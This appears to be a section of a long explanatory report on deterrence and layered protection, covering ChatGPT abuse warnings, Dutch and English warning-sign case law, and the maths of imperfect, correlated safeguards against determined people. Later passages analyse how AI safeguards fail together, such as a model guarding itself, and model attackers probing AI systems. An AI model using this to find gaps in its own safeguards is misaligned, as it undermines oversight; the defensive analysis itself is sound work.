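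### Warnings inside ChatGPT

In November 2026, OpenAI brought a similar approach to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. When someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT now warns them of the consequences and suggests where to get support, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, although specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually account closure or a report to the authorities. The company's advisers included the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Joel Scanlan, who led the reThink evaluation.

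The same month, Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone appeared to fixate on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any measured effect of the new child-abuse warnings, and Newsroom America gives no figure for one. The company did release test results for an image classifier launched on the same day, which it estimated would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The case for the warnings therefore rests for now on the earlier trials, which tested web pages and search results, not conversations with an AI system.

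ChatGPT's warnings may work somewhat better than a message alone because they come with a 24-hour pause. The pause is a mild penalty, but it starts at once and follows every attempt the system detects. Research on deterrence favours mild penalties that are prompt and consistent over severe ones that rarely come. The pause also makes the threat harder to dismiss as empty, since a person who has just lost access for a day has evidence that somebody enforces the rule, and a day is a long delay for someone acting on impulse.

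The pause can't deter people whose requests the system fails to recognise, because they see no warning and keep their access. Each undetected attempt may also teach them that the risk is low. How well the company detects such requests therefore affects how many people it deters, as well as how many requests it blocks.

OpenAI could measure the effect while still warning everyone. It could show people randomly assigned versions of the message and compare how many try again after the pause and how many contact a support service. OpenAI could not tell from its own records whether someone used another company's model during the 24-hour pause.

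## When is a warning enough, and who answers for those who ignore it?

Some people ignore every warning, and when one of them gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the site's owner should have done more. Dutch and English judges reached very different answers within a year. In a case from Maho Beach, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a sign is enough only if it is likely to lead people to avoid the danger. In a case about a lake, the UK's House of Lords held that a council did not have to protect adults from an obvious danger they had chosen to face, even though it knew that people ignored its signs.

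### The open cellar hatch

*Informatieplichten* (Jansen, 2012) explains that under Dutch law, people bear their own losses unless there is a legal ground for making someone else pay. The leading case on when that ground exists began in an Amsterdam café in February 1961, when a Coca-Cola employee collecting empty bottles opened a cellar hatch in the floor just in front of the toilet doors. He stacked three crates beside the hole and went to the bar to look for more bottles. A customer, Mathieu Duchateau, fell in on his way to the toilet and needed months to recover from a serious leg injury.

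The first court rejected his claim because it thought only extreme inattention could explain the fall. The appeal court made Coca-Cola pay half the damages. It reasoned that the employee should have expected people on their way to the toilet to be distracted, and that he could easily have blocked the hole with chairs, as the café's owner always did. Coca-Cola argued that nobody has to foresee such reckless behaviour, but the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1965.

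Dutch judges still use the four considerations from that judgment, known as the Kelderluik ("cellar hatch") factors:

- how likely people are to be careless
- how likely their carelessness is to cause an accident
- how serious the consequences could be
- how burdensome it would be to take precautions

*The Dutch 'Cellar Hatch' Judgment as a Landmark Case for Tort Law* calls these factors "strikingly similar" to a rule that the American judge Learned Hand proposed for a ship that might break loose from its moorings. Economists usually write Hand's rule as a formula, in which an owner should take a precaution if:

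burden of the precaution < probability of an accident × harm it would cause

Multiplying the first two Kelderluik factors gives the probability in this formula. Judges don't normally put numbers on any of the factors, and the legal scholars who drew the comparison doubt that the formula has much practical value. But the formula does show why a small chance of a terrible injury can justify a cheap precaution.

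### The Jetblast case

In 2000, jet blast from a departing Boeing 747 injured a Swiss visitor who was standing behind the runway fence, about 50 metres from the aircraft. Pape (2006) reports in *De betekenis van het Jetblast-arrest voor de waarschuwing in het productaansprakelijkheidsrecht* that the blast lifted her into the air and her head hit a rock. A sign on the fence warned that blast from low-flying and departing aircraft "can cause physical injury". The regional appeal court found the sign sufficient because she could have learned of the danger from it.

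On 28 May 2004 the Supreme Court overturned that decision. Its earlier rulings had mostly dealt with whether a warning was clear and specific enough. A 1996 judgment, for example, implied that a road sign about loose chippings did not also warn drivers about skidding. In the 2004 case, now known as Jetblast, the court went further and held that, to decide whether a warning is sufficient protection, judges must ask whether it can be expected to lead people to act, or refrain from acting, so that they avoid the danger.

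In terms of the C-HIP model, the appeal court considered only whether people understand a warning, while the Supreme Court's test also covers whether they act on it. Pape (2008), in *Productwaarschuwingen*, welcomes the Supreme Court's test as a more realistic view of what warnings can do.

The Supreme Court found that the appeal judges had given too little weight to the fact that the airport could expect people at the fence, where tourists kept watching take-offs despite the sign. It also found that they had disregarded the visitor's argument that the sign's wording did not make the actual danger clear.

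The case went back to the regional court, which ruled against the airport in March 2005. The judges considered the possible injuries serious and thought people were very likely to ignore the signs. The existing sign did not convey the force of the blast or how badly it could hurt someone. The court thought the airport could reasonably have been expected to add a pictogram to make the warning clearer or to post a supervisor at the fence.

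Suppose, using invented figures, that jet blast seriously injures one person every five years and that each injury costs $500,000, or $100,000 a year on average. A pictogram that costs $1,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents 1% of the injuries, while a supervisor who costs $40,000 a year has to prevent 40%. The supervisor might well do that, but to be sure, a court would need evidence of how people at the fence respond to being told to move.

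Van Boom similarly complained in *Een gewaarschuwd mens* (2005) that lawyers tend to imagine how the average person behaves when they could investigate. In one Dutch case, a bottle of fresh orange juice had exploded after several days on a kitchen table, and the court treated the danger as common knowledge. Van Boom suggested asking ten acquaintances whether they knew about it.

Van Boom was less cautious about Maho. He wrote that since people travel there from all over the world to feel the jet blast, it seemed inescapable that warnings did not help at all. But the presence of tourists at the fence, which the Supreme Court also relied on, doesn't show how many others the sign had kept away. If Van Boom was right, the pictogram the court suggested would have done little good either, and only its other suggestion, a supervisor, would have been worth paying for.

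The airport changed the sign after the case. AirlineGeeks' *St. Maarten Sees First Fatality Caused by Jetblast* (2017) later reported the first death there, of a woman behind a departing Boeing 737. By then the site also had many more signs and a daily police patrol. A new claim based on the sign's wording would therefore have been harder to win, particularly as the woman's family said she had understood the risk. Her lawyers could still have argued that the airport knew people kept ignoring the signs.

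### Does the test condemn every warning that fails?

The Dutch law professor Ivo Giesen argued that the Supreme Court had set the standard too high. If someone gets hurt despite a warning, the warning evidently did not lead that person to avoid the danger, so it must have been inadequate and whoever put it up has to pay. On this reading, the court had introduced strict liability (liability without fault) into an area of law that is supposed to require fault.

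Pape replied in 2006 that Giesen had drawn too sweeping a conclusion. The test is what an owner could have expected beforehand of the average person, and one person's failure to obey doesn't settle that. An owner need not plan for the unforeseeable behaviour of what she called an "enkele gek", a lone madman. The injured person also has to prove that the warning was inadequate, for instance by showing that a clearer one was available, and that the inadequacy caused the injury. The owner can answer that this person would have ignored even a warning that most people would have followed.

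In her later article, Pape gives the example of a manufacturer that tests a warning on a representative group and finds that it works for 80% of them. Someone who then ignores the warning and gets hurt has probably not behaved like the average user, and she would count that in the manufacturer's favour.

Pape has the better reading of the court's words, because an expectation is something an owner forms before an accident. But she accepts that when people regularly ignore a warning, their carelessness becomes foreseeable and the owner must account for it. Giesen's worry therefore still has some force at places like Maho, where people ignore the signs every day. An owner there can't rely on the "lone madman" argument and may have to do more, if the Kelderluik factors justify it.

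The average also depends on whom the court includes. If 1,000 people visit a beach and a sign keeps 800 of them away from the fence, the average visitor heeds the sign, but none of the 200 at the fence do. An owner could therefore pass the test if the court counts every visitor and fail it if the court counts only those at the fence. Even if the owner passes, 200 people are still in danger, so the owner's duty ought to depend also on how badly they could be hurt and what it would cost to protect them.

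Pape limits the duty further. Many people keep smoking despite the warnings on cigarette packets, but she thinks they are responsible for that choice and the law can't reasonably demand more of the manufacturer. The people who hold the fence at Maho also do so despite a warning. The best reason to treat them differently is that nearly everyone knows smoking is harmful, while many tourists have probably never thought about what a jet engine can do to an adult 50 metres away.

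For dangerous machines at work, the Supreme Court went further in November 2005. A worker had lost his fingertips when he put his hand into a meat-packing machine to free some jammed film. The machine had protective covers, an emergency stop button and a sticker warning of amputation. After the accident, the employer closed the gap with a protective strip. The court held that people who use a machine every day become less careful, so warnings will not always be enough. An employer must first find out whether a physical measure could prevent the accident or make the machine safer. The employer may rely on a warning only if that isn't possible, and the warning must be effective. This is close to the hierarchy of controls that safety engineers use.

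### The lake at Brereton Heath

On 6 May 1995, a very hot day, 18-year-old John Tomlinson went with friends to Brereton Heath Country Park in Cheshire, England, according to Mondaq's *The House of Lords restrict occupiers liability for accidents*. He dived from a standing position into shallow water in the lake, hit his head on the bottom and broke his neck, which left him paralysed from the neck down.

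The lake was a flooded quarry of 14 acres (about 6 hectares). In hot weather, families came to its sandy banks to sunbathe, paddle and play, according to Litigation Letter's *Liability to trespasser*. The council had long banned swimming, but many people swam anyway. Notices at the entrance read "Dangerous water. No swimming", according to the case summary *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council*, and rangers sometimes tried to stop swimmers, some of whom were rude to them. Mondaq's *House of Lords reviews duty of occupiers* reports that visitors also received leaflets explaining the dangers.

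In 2002 the Court of Appeal ruled for Tomlinson by two to one. The majority held that notices were not enough when the council knew they were ineffective, Litigation Letter reported. It also held that the council should have acted on recommendations to plant over the beaches, which would have deterred swimmers. The court held the two councils that managed the lake one-third responsible, according to Estates Gazette's *Lords rule on duty owed to trespassers*, so Tomlinson would have borne two-thirds of the loss. The Dutch Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning two years later.

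The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously overturned the ruling on 31 July 2003. The trial judge had found that the lake was no more dangerous than any ordinary stretch of open water in England. Lord Hoffmann concluded that the risk came from what Tomlinson chose to do there, not from the state of the lake. Tomlinson was an adult, nobody had put pressure on him, and he knew the lake well. The council did not even owe him a warning, because he would have learned nothing new from a sign.

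If people want to climb mountains, go hang-gliding or dive into lakes, Lord Hoffmann wrote, "that is their affair". A landowner may forbid such things but does not normally have to prevent them. The fact that visitors ignore the signs, he added, "cannot create a duty to take other steps to protect them".

He also objected to what everyone else would lose through the extra protection. Most visitors enjoyed the beaches without endangering anyone, but the Court of Appeal had not mentioned them. After the accident, the councils destroyed the beaches. One council officer said he regretted this but saw no other way to avoid liability for an injured swimmer. Lord Hobhouse added that the law should not spoil other people's enjoyment to protect a "foolhardy or reckless few", and asked whether every tree had to be cut down because some youths might climb one and fall.

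A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the lost visits matter. If 100,000 people a year visit the beaches and one diver breaks his neck every 20 years, planting over the beaches takes away two million visits for each such injury it prevents. Both the loss and the benefit would be smaller in practice, because some visitors would find another beach and some divers would find another lake.

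The argument is weaker where people misjudge the danger. The judges called the risk of diving into shallow water obvious, which is plausible for someone who knew the lake well. But they did not ask other visitors, and a danger that seems obvious to an owner may not be obvious to the public, as with rip currents. The argument also assumes an adult who is free to walk away, so it doesn't easily extend to a small child or to a worker who has to keep a machine running.

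### Where the two cases differ

| | Maho Beach | Brereton Heath |
|---|---|---|
| Did the owner know that people ignored the signs? | Yes | Yes |
| What created the danger? | Aircraft using the airport | The swimmer's own dive |
| Was the danger obvious? | The wind was, but its force and the likely injuries were less so | Yes, according to the trial judge |
| What more could the owner have done? | Add a pictogram or post a supervisor | Plant over the beaches |
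| What would other visitors have lost? | Very little | The beaches |

The burden of taking precautions explains part of the difference in outcomes. Foreseeability doesn't, since the airport and the councils could both see people ignoring the signs. Under the Kelderluik factors, Dutch judges could also have decided that destroying a popular beach was too much to require. The Swiss visitor's claim would have been much weaker if she had insisted that the airport close the road and the beach.

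Part of the difference is who created the danger. Lord Hoffmann accepted that a council could be responsible if it allowed speedboats among swimmers, and Lord Hutton thought the same might be true of dark, murky water in an indoor pool. Jet blast resembles the speedboats more than the natural depth of a lake, so an English court might also have expected more of the airport.

The courts still disagree about what follows when people keep ignoring a sign. Under the Dutch test, this is evidence that the sign does not protect people, and the owner has to consider a stronger measure. In the Lords' view, adults who ignore a warning about an obvious danger have chosen to take the risk. The Dutch approach works better for a danger that people tend to underestimate, particularly if the stronger measure would only slightly inconvenience other visitors. The Lords' approach is more convincing when people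 understand the danger and the only effective barrier would take away something many others enjoy.

Liability also affects what owners do before anyone gets hurt. Pape hopes that the Dutch test will encourage manufacturers to study how people really use their products, though she notes that hardly anyone has researched whether liability law prevents accidents. At Brereton Heath, the councils destroyed the beaches because they feared liability, without finding out whether a smaller change would have been enough.

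### When the person who ignores the sign endangers others

In both cases, the person who ignored the sign was the one injured, and the argument from free choice depends on this. Lord Hobhouse defended people's liberty to engage in pastimes that are dangerous but "otherwise harmless". Flying a drone near a landing aircraft is not harmless, because it endangers passengers who have not accepted the risk, and the drone's owner can't accept it for them.

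When a sign is aimed at people who might endanger others, it doesn't matter whether the danger is obvious to them. Jansen quotes a Roman legal text about a man who prunes a tree beside a public road and kills a passer-by with a falling branch. He is liable if he failed to shout in time for the passer-by to get out of the way. The shout matters because it reaches the person in danger, who can then move. A sign telling tourists not to fly drones reaches only the people who might cause the harm. The passengers a drone could endanger never see the sign, and couldn't avoid the drone if they did.

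Pape's "lone madman" argument also becomes weaker. Designing a warning for the average visitor is reasonable when reckless people mainly endanger themselves, but the average visitor's behaviour is a poor guide to the risk when one reckless person could bring down an aircraft. Suppose only one visitor in 100,000 would throw something at an engine and a million people visit each year. The airport can't know who will do it, but it should expect about ten such people a year. The chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000.

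Courts also divide the loss differently when the injured person was not the careless one. Duchateau bore half of his own loss, and the Court of Appeal would have left Tomlinson to bear two-thirds of his, but an injured passenger has done nothing that would justify reducing their compensation. In a 1973 Dutch case, a leaking hot-water bottle seriously injured a baby, who could not have taken any precautions. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must allow for some people not taking the necessary precautions.

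The Kelderluik factors still apply, because judges can weigh a stranger's injury just as they weigh a visitor's. When one act could hurt more people, the expected harm is greater, and an owner can reasonably have to bear a greater burden to prevent it. The loss to harmless visitors still counts, as Lord Hoffmann insisted, but judges must weigh it against a much larger harm. Searching everyone's bags at Maho would be hard to justify to keep people off the fence, but it might be reasonable to keep drones away from a runway if it worked and no less intrusive measure would.

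## How much protection do several imperfect layers give a mixed population?

Several imperfect layers can stop nearly everyone in a mixed population and still let most determined people through. If those people also do the most damage, barriers that stop 95% of people may prevent only about half of the harm.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of the British psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares the defences of a hospital or power station to slices of Swiss cheese. Each alarm, procedure or watchful person is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident normally happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that the model took about ten years to develop and that the engineer John Wreathall directly influenced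 it.

Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people on the spot, such as a parent who props open a pool gate. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, such as a gate that doesn't latch by itself. Latent conditions can exist for years without causing harm, but an inspector can find them before anyone gets hurt.

The model explains why layers are worth having even if every one of them leaks. A pass rate is the probability that a person of a given type gets past a given layer. If the layers fail independently, which means that getting past one tells us nothing about the chance of getting past the next, the pass rates multiply:

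chance of getting past every layer = pass rate 1 × pass rate 2 × pass rate 3 × …

Two independent layers with pass rates of 10% and 20% together let through 2%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion times, so they protect far better than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

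Figures like this can make near-perfect safety look easier to achieve than it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which states the same rule for AI systems, complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on who is trying to get past it. Reason was mostly concerned with accidents, such as a wrong dose of medicine, where nobody is looking for holes in the hospital's procedures. A person who wants to get through does look for holes, and can try again another day if they are closed.

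### Adding up the harm

In a mixed-intent population, the pass rates have to be multiplied separately for each type of person. The residual harm is then the sum over all the types:

residual harm = sum over types of (number of people × harm per person × product of that type's pass rates)

Suppose 10,000 people face three similar layers. Of these people, 9,000 are unaware of the danger or the rule, 900 are tempted and 100 are determined. (The example leaves out careless people to keep the sum short.) The pass rates in the table are invented, but each layer works well on most people and badly on the determined.

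| Type | Number | Pass rate at each layer | Get past three layers | Get past six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 9,000 | 0.30 | 243 | 7 |
| Tempted | 900 | 0.60 | 194 | 42 |
| Determined | 100 | 0.95 | 86 | 74 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 523 | 122 |

(The last column seems to add up to 123 because of rounding.)

Someone who knew only the average pass rate would underestimate how many people get past every layer. At the first layer, 3,335 of the 10,000 people get through, an average pass rate of 33.35%. Applying this rate at each of three layers predicts that 371 people will get past all of them, but 523 do. For six layers, the same method predicts 14 people, but 122 get through, nearly nine times as many.

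The average is misleading because the mix of people changes from layer to layer. Determined people are 1% of those who arrive, 16% of those who get past three layers and 60% of those who get past six. So although all six layers are equally good, the share of people reaching each layer who get past it rises from 33% at the first to 43% at the third and 72% at the sixth. An inspector who looked only at the sixth might think it was broken. The share of people who ignored each successive warning on Pornhub rose in a similar way.

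Suppose that each determined person does 100 units of harm and everyone else does one. With no barriers, the crowd would do 19,900 units: 9,900 from the unaware and tempted, and 10,000 from the determined. Three layers reduce this to about 9,011 units. They stop 95% of the people but only 55% of the harm, because they rarely stop the 100 determined people, who account for about half of the potential harm. Those people do 95% of the harm that remains.

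Adding three more layers of the same sort cuts the number of people who get through by a further 77%, but cuts the harm by only 18%.

Improving the layers against determined people would prevent more harm than improving them against unaware people. If the pass rate for determined people fell from 0.95 to 0.80 at each of the three layers, the share of harm prevented would rise from 55% to 72%. If the pass rate for unaware people fell from 0.30 to 0.10 instead, it would rise only to 56%. The improvement against unaware people would be much easier to see, though, because it would stop another 234 people, while the other would stop only about 35 more.

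If everyone does the same amount of harm, these priorities change. Three layers then prevent 95% of the harm, and nearly half of the rest comes from unaware people. Authorities should worry most about the largest group at a beach where swimmers mainly endanger themselves, but more about the smallest group near a runway, where one person could endanger an aircraft full of passengers.

### Independent for each person, correlated across the crowd

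In this example the layers are independent for each type of person, so a determined person who has passed the first layer is no more likely than before to pass the second. But the layers are correlated across the whole crowd, because people who have passed the first are more likely to be determined, and determined people are more likely to pass the second.

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. They hoped the programs would contain different mistakes, so that a vote among them would correct individual errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that even programs written with no contact between the teams fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make a randomly chosen program fail. Some inputs are almost always harder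 than others, and the hard ones tend to make several programs fail at once.

For two programs, the result is:

chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

The variance measures how much the failure rate differs from one input to another. The same algebra applies to barriers, with people in place of inputs and layers in place of programs. In the example above, the square of the average pass rate is 0.1112 and the variance across people is 0.0112. They add up to 0.1224, so about 1,224 people get past the first two layers, compared with 1,112 if everyone had the average pass rate.

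Eckhardt and Lee also gave an example with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another, and chance decides which condition applies to both. Two tails come up 16% of the time under the first condition and 36% under the second, which averages to 26%. Each coin lands tails half of the time overall, so the figure would be 25% if the coins were independent.

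Assuming that layers fail independently can greatly understate the risk when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time. In the example, both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because nearly all the failures come from two difficult inputs.

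Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar pattern in real programs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of a program through a million tests, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. We should therefore expect correlated layers to protect less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, but correlation is a poor reason to remove them.

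### Choosing layers that stop different people

Layers can also do better than independence predicts if each one is good at stopping the people the others miss. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, extended the software result to deliberate attacks. For two systems that look for intruders on a network, they give:

chance that both miss an attack = average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance

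The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if B is especially good at catching what A misses. The two best systems may therefore make a worse pair than one of them combined with a weaker system that misses different attacks.

To see how much this can matter, suppose we replace the third layer in the earlier example with one aimed at determined people, perhaps a background check that hardly affects anyone with an ordinary record. The new layer lets through 95% of the unaware and 60% of the tempted but only 30% of the determined.

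| Third layer | Pass rate across the whole crowd | People who get past all three layers | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first two | 33% | 523 | 55% |
| Aimed at determined people | 91% | 991 | 82% |

In a trial on an ordinary crowd, the new layer would stop only 9% of people and look almost useless. As the third layer, it lets nearly twice as many people through as the old one but cuts the remaining harm by more than half. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring a defence separately against each category of attack. An average depends on the mixture of attacks in the test, but attackers decide the mixture in practice.

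Adding a central kerb to an ordinary railway crossing gate uses the same principle, because the kerb stops drivers who would have gone round the gate.

### One weakness behind several layers

Layers can also fail together because they share a weakness, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This can happen even in a population where everyone is alike. Reason notes that the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems, so a few people's decisions disabled several layers.

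A simple way to include this is to let c be the chance that a single cause opens every layer at once:

chance of getting past every layer = c + (1 − c) × product of the pass rates

If the ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. Adding a 1% chance of something that defeats all ten raises that to about one in a hundred. Another ten safeguards with the same shared weakness would make practically no difference. In the extreme case that Dung and Mai describe, where each safeguard fails only when all the others do, ten safeguards protect no better than one.

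Whether a weakness is shared depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. Physically attacking all 13 sites would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so would guessing a different password for each. But if all the servers have the same software flaw, an attacker who uses it to get into one can get into the others with little extra effort. Spreading the servers around the world protects them against fires and floods but not against this kind of attack.

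According to *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), some AI developers make this mistake when they train a model to follow rules more reliably and add firmly worded instructions. They believe they have several layers, but the paper argues that they have only strengthened one. It also advises against using the same model to guard itself, since whatever fools the model may fool the guard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that when one AI model writes, defends and tests software, all three stages inherit the model's blind spots.

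Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven general causes of failure, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques are vulnerable to many of the same causes, though to varying degrees. Their analysis is theoretical and mainly concerns AI systems that go wrong by themselves, so it does not estimate how often safeguards against human misuse fail together.

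Shared weaknesses matter most when each layer is strong. In the earlier example, 243 of the 9,000 unaware people get past three independent layers, but 2,700 would get past if all three layers failed on the same people. The difference is small for the 100 determined people. Each layer stops 5 of them, so three layers stop 5 if their weaknesses are identical and at most 15 if they differ. Making weak layers more independent therefore can't replace adding a layer that stops determined people.

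### Eighteen layers against a bomb

*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) estimates the chance that a terrorist organisation could bring down an American airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. The estimate multiplies probabilities across 18 obstacles and assumes that nothing had deterred the attackers beforehand. Twelve of the obstacles come before boarding, including intelligence work and checkpoint screening. Four are people on board who might step in. The last two are the possibilities that the bomb is defective and that the aircraft survives the explosion.

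The researchers estimated that checkpoint screening had a 30% chance of stopping the attack, and that most of the other obstacles had a 5% chance or less. Together, the 18 obstacles still stop an estimated 93.1% of attempts. Multiplying the estimates in stages shows that about 31% of attempts get past all the measures before boarding, and 21% also get past the people on board. Two-thirds of those remaining attempts then fail because the bomb is defective or the aircraft survives, which are not normally considered security measures. This leaves 6.9% of attempts that succeed.

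The result also depends on the type of attacker. Stewart and Mueller assumed that police and intelligence agencies are less likely to notice someone working alone, but that the checkpoint is more likely to catch them. These two differences almost exactly cancel out. But a lone attacker's chance of success still falls to about 2%, because Stewart and Mueller put the chance of a defective bomb at 80%, compared with 35% for an organisation. The organisation is closer to the determined person in the earlier example, since it can put more skill and effort into the attempt.

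These figures depend partly on judgment because there was little data on how often each layer works. For many layers, the researchers chose a phrase such as "probably not" and converted it into a probability, in that case 25%. They also assumed that the layers are independent. They argue that this is mostly reasonable because, for example, a sniffer dog works equally well whether or not an air marshal is on the plane. But they note that passengers may be less willing to tackle an attacker if they know a marshal is aboard.

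Changing the estimates to test the result usually moved the overall risk reduction by no more than four percentage points. But a small change in the share of attacks stopped can be a large proportional change in the share that succeed. If the attackers reach the airport undetected, the first four layers do nothing and the risk reduction falls from 93.1% to 88.0%. The chance of success then rises from 6.9% to 12.0%, an increase of about three-quarters.

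Adding a layer can also make the others less effective. EHS Today's *New Reports Recommend Review of Aviation Security Measures* describes research which found that layers sometimes reinforce one another, but that more are not always better. For example, an air marshal's presence might make 200 passengers less ready to help.

### Trying again

So far each person has made one attempt. Someone who can keep trying has a much better chance:

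chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of getting past every layer, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, whether one person makes them all or 100 people try once each. Halving the chance per attempt to 0.5% reduces this to 39%, but 200 attempts bring it back to 63%. Where attempts are free and unlimited, a stronger barrier only delays a persistent person.

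In the example with three layers, a determined person succeeds on 86% of attempts, so 98% of determined people get through within two attempts. A tempted person succeeds on 22% of attempts and would have a 70% chance of getting through within five, but most tempted people presumably give up sooner. Repeated attempts therefore further increase the share of determined people among those who get through.

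The formula assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier ones. If instead one person in 100 knows a way through and the others can never find one, only 1% of people succeed however often they all try. For a given average chance of success, differences between people therefore increase the number who get past several layers in a row but reduce the number who succeed at least once in several attempts. Learning weakens the protection, because someone who finds out why an attempt failed has a better chance next time.

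Exclusion changes the arithmetic much more. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a chance e that somebody catches the person and shuts them out for good. The person can succeed now, or fail without getting caught and be back where they started. If P is the chance of ever succeeding:

P = s + (1 − s) × (1 − e) × P

Solving for P gives:

P = s ÷ (s + e − s × e)

With s at 1% and e at 5%, P is 0.01 ÷ 0.0595, or about 17%. Without exclusion, a person who never gave up would eventually succeed. With exclusion, a person gets about 17 attempts on average before succeeding or getting caught.

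Detecting attempts can reduce risk as much as blocking them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the person excluded, someone who keeps trying has about a 17% chance of ever succeeding. Doubling the chance of exclusion to 10% cuts that to about 9%, and so does halving the success rate to 0.5%. A layer that often fails to stop people may still be useful if it records who tried.

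However, the exclusion has to last. Someone who can return under new names, using five identities in all, has a 60% chance of succeeding with at least one. The exclusion also has to apply to the right people, because a false positive (a legitimate act that a barrier blocks or flags as harmful) could shut out someone who meant no harm.

### When is an attempt worth the cost?

Many people who could eventually get through never try, because it isn't worth the trouble. If a single attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, the expected gain from it is s × gain. A person who weighs up costs and benefits tries only if this is greater than c, which means that:

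gain > cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The right-hand side is also the expected cost of trying until an attempt succeeds, since that takes 1 ÷ s attempts on average. If each attempt takes $2 worth of time and succeeds 1% of the time, getting through costs $200 on average. That deters someone who would gain $150 but not someone who would gain $10,000. The cost can include effort, embarrassment and delay as well as money.

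The condition explains why a barrier that anyone could eventually get past can still keep most people out, and it shows when more layers will add little protection. If a tempted person gets through each layer 60% of the time, the expected cost of success is 4.6 times the cost of one attempt with three layers and 21 times with six. If a determined person gets through each layer 95% of the time, it is 1.17 times with three layers and only 1.36 times with six. At $2 per attempt, even six layers hold back only those determined people who would gain less than $2.72.

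Exclusion adds to the cost. If a person who gets caught loses something worth K, such as an account or a licence, the condition becomes:

gain > (c + (1 − s) × e × K) ÷ s

If each failure carries a 5% chance of exclusion, and exclusion means losing $500, the gain needed to justify trying rises from $200 to $2,675. This is Becker's model of crime with effort and the chance of failure included. Here too, a barrier that looks easy to get past will attract attempts even if it is actually hard.

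### How much discovery and repair deters an attacker?

A defender can also improve barriers over time by finding holes and closing them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, asked when this is enough to protect an AI system. Their first model assumes that each round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding each remaining way to attack the system, that the defender repairs whatever the testing finds, and that later changes never undo a repair.

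If the number of possible attacks is fixed and finite, these assumptions guarantee that the defender eventually closes all of them. The chance that any remain open after t rounds is at most:

number of attacks × (1 − minimum chance of discovery)ᵗ

If a defender has a 5% chance per round of finding each of 1,000 possible attacks, they can be 99% sure of having closed them all after 231 rounds.

Fixing the cause of a whole family of attacks is much faster than fixing each attack separately. Suppose each round finds one of 1,000 attacks at random, including ones already fixed. Fixing them one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 10 equal families and each fix closes a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds.

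The guarantee is weaker when new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because a system accepts longer conversations. The defender will still eventually block any particular attack, but there may always be another that works. The guarantee also assumes that repairs last, and Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. If the defender learns of an attack only because someone has used it, the repair comes too late to prevent the first harm.

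Their second model adds an attacker who responds to incentives. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits itself first and the other sees this before choosing. The defender chooses how fast to find weaknesses (m) and how fast to repair the system after a break-in (μ). The attacker then chooses how much effort (a) to put into finding a weakness first, and pays for all of it in advance. The attacker's expected payoff is:

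payoff = (v ÷ μ) × (r × a) ÷ (r × a + m) − c × a

Here v is the attacker's gain per unit of time during a break-in, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds a weakness, and c is the cost of that unit of effort. A break-in lasts 1 ÷ μ on average, so its average value to the attacker is v ÷ μ. The fraction in the middle is the attacker's chance of winning the race.

When the attacker makes very little effort, each unit adds about r ÷ m to the chance of winning. Further units add less and less, so if the first one doesn't pay for itself, none will. The attacker therefore stays away when:

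m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

Rearranged, the condition is that the gain from a successful break-in (v ÷ μ) is no more than the cost per unit of effort (c) divided by the success rate per unit (r ÷ m). The same condition applies to a person deciding whether to make a single attempt. Because m and μ are multiplied together, doubling the speed of repair deters an attacker as much as doubling the speed of discovery.

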